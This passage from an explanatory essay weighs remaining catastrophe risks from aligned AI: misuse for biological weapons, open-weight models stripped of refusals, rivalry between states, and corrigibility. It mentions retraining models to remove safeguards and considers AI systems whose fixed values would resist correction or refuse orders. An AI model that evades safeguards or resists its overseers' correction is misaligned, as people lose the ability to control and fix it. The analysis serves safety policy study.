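| Fully reliable | 1% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Here the first improvement increases the total risk, but the second removes far more risk than it adds, so stopping after the first would be a mistake.

Alignment research also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without training in helpfulness would be much less dangerous in the first place. That is probably true, but companies will train their models to be helpful anyway, because few people would pay for them otherwise. Without training in refusal, the realistic result is a helpful model that refuses nothing. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) warns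 that governments could abuse alignment methods, but opposes stopping the research, partly because terrorists could use models much more easily without safeguards.

The trade-off is probably more serious in military uses. A general has little use for an unreliable planning system, so alignment may determine whether the armed forces adopt the system at all. Refusal training offers little protection if they order a version without it.

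Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend what they call uniform improvements, which reduce one risk without raising the other. These include slowing an AI race, having outsiders assess a model before its release, making companies liable for harm, and checking who their customers are.

### When nobody can judge the user's purpose

Safeguards work best when a request is plainly dangerous. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for work that could support biological weapons. The work in all five cases could also have had peaceful uses, such as new treatments, and Anthropic does not say that any of the scientists intended harm. Engadget's headline, "Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research", therefore overstates the evidence.

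The safeguards had mixed results. In one case they kept a researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave limited help. In two others the filters let most of the work through, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds. Anthropic could ban the users without proving bad intent because they had broken its rules on where people may use its models, but one operator was back within days.

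Like the model, the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the Soviet biological weapons program thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A model could question such a scientist at length, get honest answers and still not learn the work's purpose.

These cases don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and sees only its own service. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all of them would have stopped much harmless research.

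*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why better advice cannot always solve this problem. It models an attacker and a defender who have exactly opposed interests and both receive an AI's advice. The attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender. In almost all games of the kind it studies, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily work out the attacker's. An AI that always gives the defender enough information to play perfectly must therefore do the same for the attacker.

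In a simpler example, a defender and another player each choose one of two places to look for a treasure, and they split it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each expects half of the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender expects three quarters. If the AI tells both, each again expects half.

Some advice can still help one side more than the other. In another of their games, the AI raises the defender's expected share from a half to three quarters by publishing only the facts that the defender can use. Advice about cleaning indoor air similarly favors the defender, but with knowledge of how a virus causes disease, it is harder to separate what helps the defender from what helps an attacker.

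One remedy is to learn more about the user. Anthropic concludes that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through trusted-user programs, which check people's identities and institutions. These checks should work fairly well against lone attackers, but less well against a government that hides a weapons program inside a respectable institute. They would also shut out honest scientists whose institutions nobody can verify.

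### When a capable model spreads

Trusted access also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can download the model, run it without the developer's monitoring, and train it further to remove its refusals.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) broadly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a biological example. In August 2025, OpenAI tested an open model before releasing it, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

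A few months is a short time to prepare. Suppose open models reach a dangerous level six months after closed ones, and the necessary defenses take four years to build. People are then exposed for three and a half years. If the open models add half a percentage point of biological risk a year, the exposure adds 1.75 points, which is more than all the nuclear and biological risk in the first example.

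There are reasons to expect less harm than this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and adapting the largest open models takes expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about lone attackers, but not about states or a wealthy sect like Aum Shinrikyo. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is weak evidence at best, because earlier models could do much less.

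Nobody can recall a published model, so developers have to test it before release, including by trying to remove its safeguards. Companies also need to protect closed models from theft. Neither measure works for long if a company in another country releases a similar model, so lasting protection has to come from defenses that work whatever the attacker's model can do. Governments could also agree on rules for release. The Singapore document calls managing open-weight risks an area of mutual interest, since the models cross borders and no single developer can control them.

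### When rival states each have obedient AI

Rivals that can use AI to track each other's missiles may face a prisoner's dilemma, like rivals in an AI race. Suppose each system reduces its owner's expected losses by 5 units and raises the other side's by 8. Both governments then deploy their systems, and each ends up 3 units worse off. More accurate systems could make this worse, especially if one side expects AI to shift power against it.

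More generally, Großmann says that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems do not necessarily behave well as a group. One of the experiments he cites compared single models with organizations of models, all trained on the same ethical principles. The organizations were better at reaching business goals but worse at following the principles. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites establishes that the individual systems were perfectly aligned.

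Making each AI system more obedient would not help the two rivals. They need an agreement that limits what both deploy and a way to check compliance. If they cannot agree, each side can at least make the other's tracking less frightening by keeping forces that can survive an attack.

### When the AI means well but is wrong

An AI can be aligned with its users' goals and still give bad advice, because it has the facts wrong, as with the Chinese ship, or because nobody knows the relevant facts yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company with apparently harmless research, which becomes dangerous when someone discovers a pathogen that works in a related way. Calling the system misaligned would make little sense, because nobody could have known of the danger.

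Even correct information can hurt the side it is meant to help. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. The defender could be, for example, a state whose missiles may or may not survive a first strike. Without AI, the attacker is willing to risk only a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 points whether it is strong or weak.

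If the defender now has an honest AI that can prove the defender's strength, the attacker leaves a strong defender alone, which is worth 3 points to the defender. But the attacker can now infer weakness from silence, and a weak defender suffers a major attack worth −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI made no mistake and was trying to help. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

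Procedural remedies include checking important claims against independent evidence, avoiding irreversible actions, and deciding before a crisis what AI systems will disclose. Rare errors also add up. If a system makes one serious mistake in every ten million tasks and performs a hundred million tasks a day, we should expect ten a day.

### Would AI with good values solve the problem?

Perhaps developers should aim to give an AI good values rather than make it obedient. Such an AI might refuse to help a terrorist, and might look for a settlement when its government asks for a plan of attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be so much more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Good values would help against malicious users, but less when the user's purpose is hidden or the AI has its facts wrong,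 and not at all once someone has retrained a copy to remove those values.

Someone would also have to choose the values. People disagree about when force is justified, and Großmann stresses that their values change over time, partly because of AI. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose using principles that come from a fair process. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that people would have to agree on what makes a process fair.

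Protecting an AI's good values from change also conflicts with keeping the AI open to correction. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, which means that people can correct its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can also redirect a corrigible system to terrible purposes. But making the system's goals unchangeable would prevent people from fixing mistakes in them.

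States might not use such a system even if developers knew how to build it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and an unconstrained AI that can also betray the other side. Everyone can see which system the other person uses. At first, the moral AI makes cooperation possible because others can trust that it will cooperate. But selfish people do better by exploiting its users, so selfishness spreads and demand for the moral AI eventually disappears.

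The result changes if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses unconstrained AI. In one possible outcome, everybody then adopts the moral AI and nobody gains by being selfish, though other outcomes still favor selfish people. Governments could also refuse to share technology or intelligence with states that use unconstrained systems. But they cannot refuse to have a nuclear rival, so this protection is weaker in the nuclear case. The model also assumes that more successful types become more common over generations, which fits a large population better than nine nuclear powers.

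A recent American dispute gives some direct evidence. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it labeled the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

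The case suggests that a powerful government may reject a supplier that limits how it can use AI. Governments may still accept some limits, since several have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. An army would probably find it harder to accept a system that refused orders because of its own values than a company's written terms, which the army can at least read and negotiate in peacetime.

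Good values therefore look more useful against biological weapons than against nuclear war. Nearly every government has joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so a state whose AI refuses to help make them loses little that it openly claims to want. But nuclear powers regard their weapons as essential to their defense. They are unlikely to buy a system that might refuse to support those weapons, or to trust a mediator whose values a rival helped to choose.

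### Getting below 1 percent

The other measures have to reduce risk substantially. Suppose that the 2 percent risk without advanced AI is 0.5 percent nuclear and 1.5 percent biological, and that aligned AI doubles the biological part if governments and companies do nothing else. The table adds the other measures one at a time, using invented numbers for their effects.

| Situation | Loss of control | Nuclear | Biological | Total |
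|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Aligned AI, no other measures | 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Access limits, safeguards and defenses stop four fifths of biological catastrophes | 1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Agreements also halve nuclear risk | 1% | 0.25% | 0.6% | 1.85% |

In this example, aligned AI makes the world safer than no advanced AI would only after people have acted on both dangers. Loss of control then makes up more than half of the remaining risk. Halving the risk of loss of control would lower the total risk by another 0.5 percentage points, twice as much as the nuclear agreements did, so alignment research would still be well worth funding.
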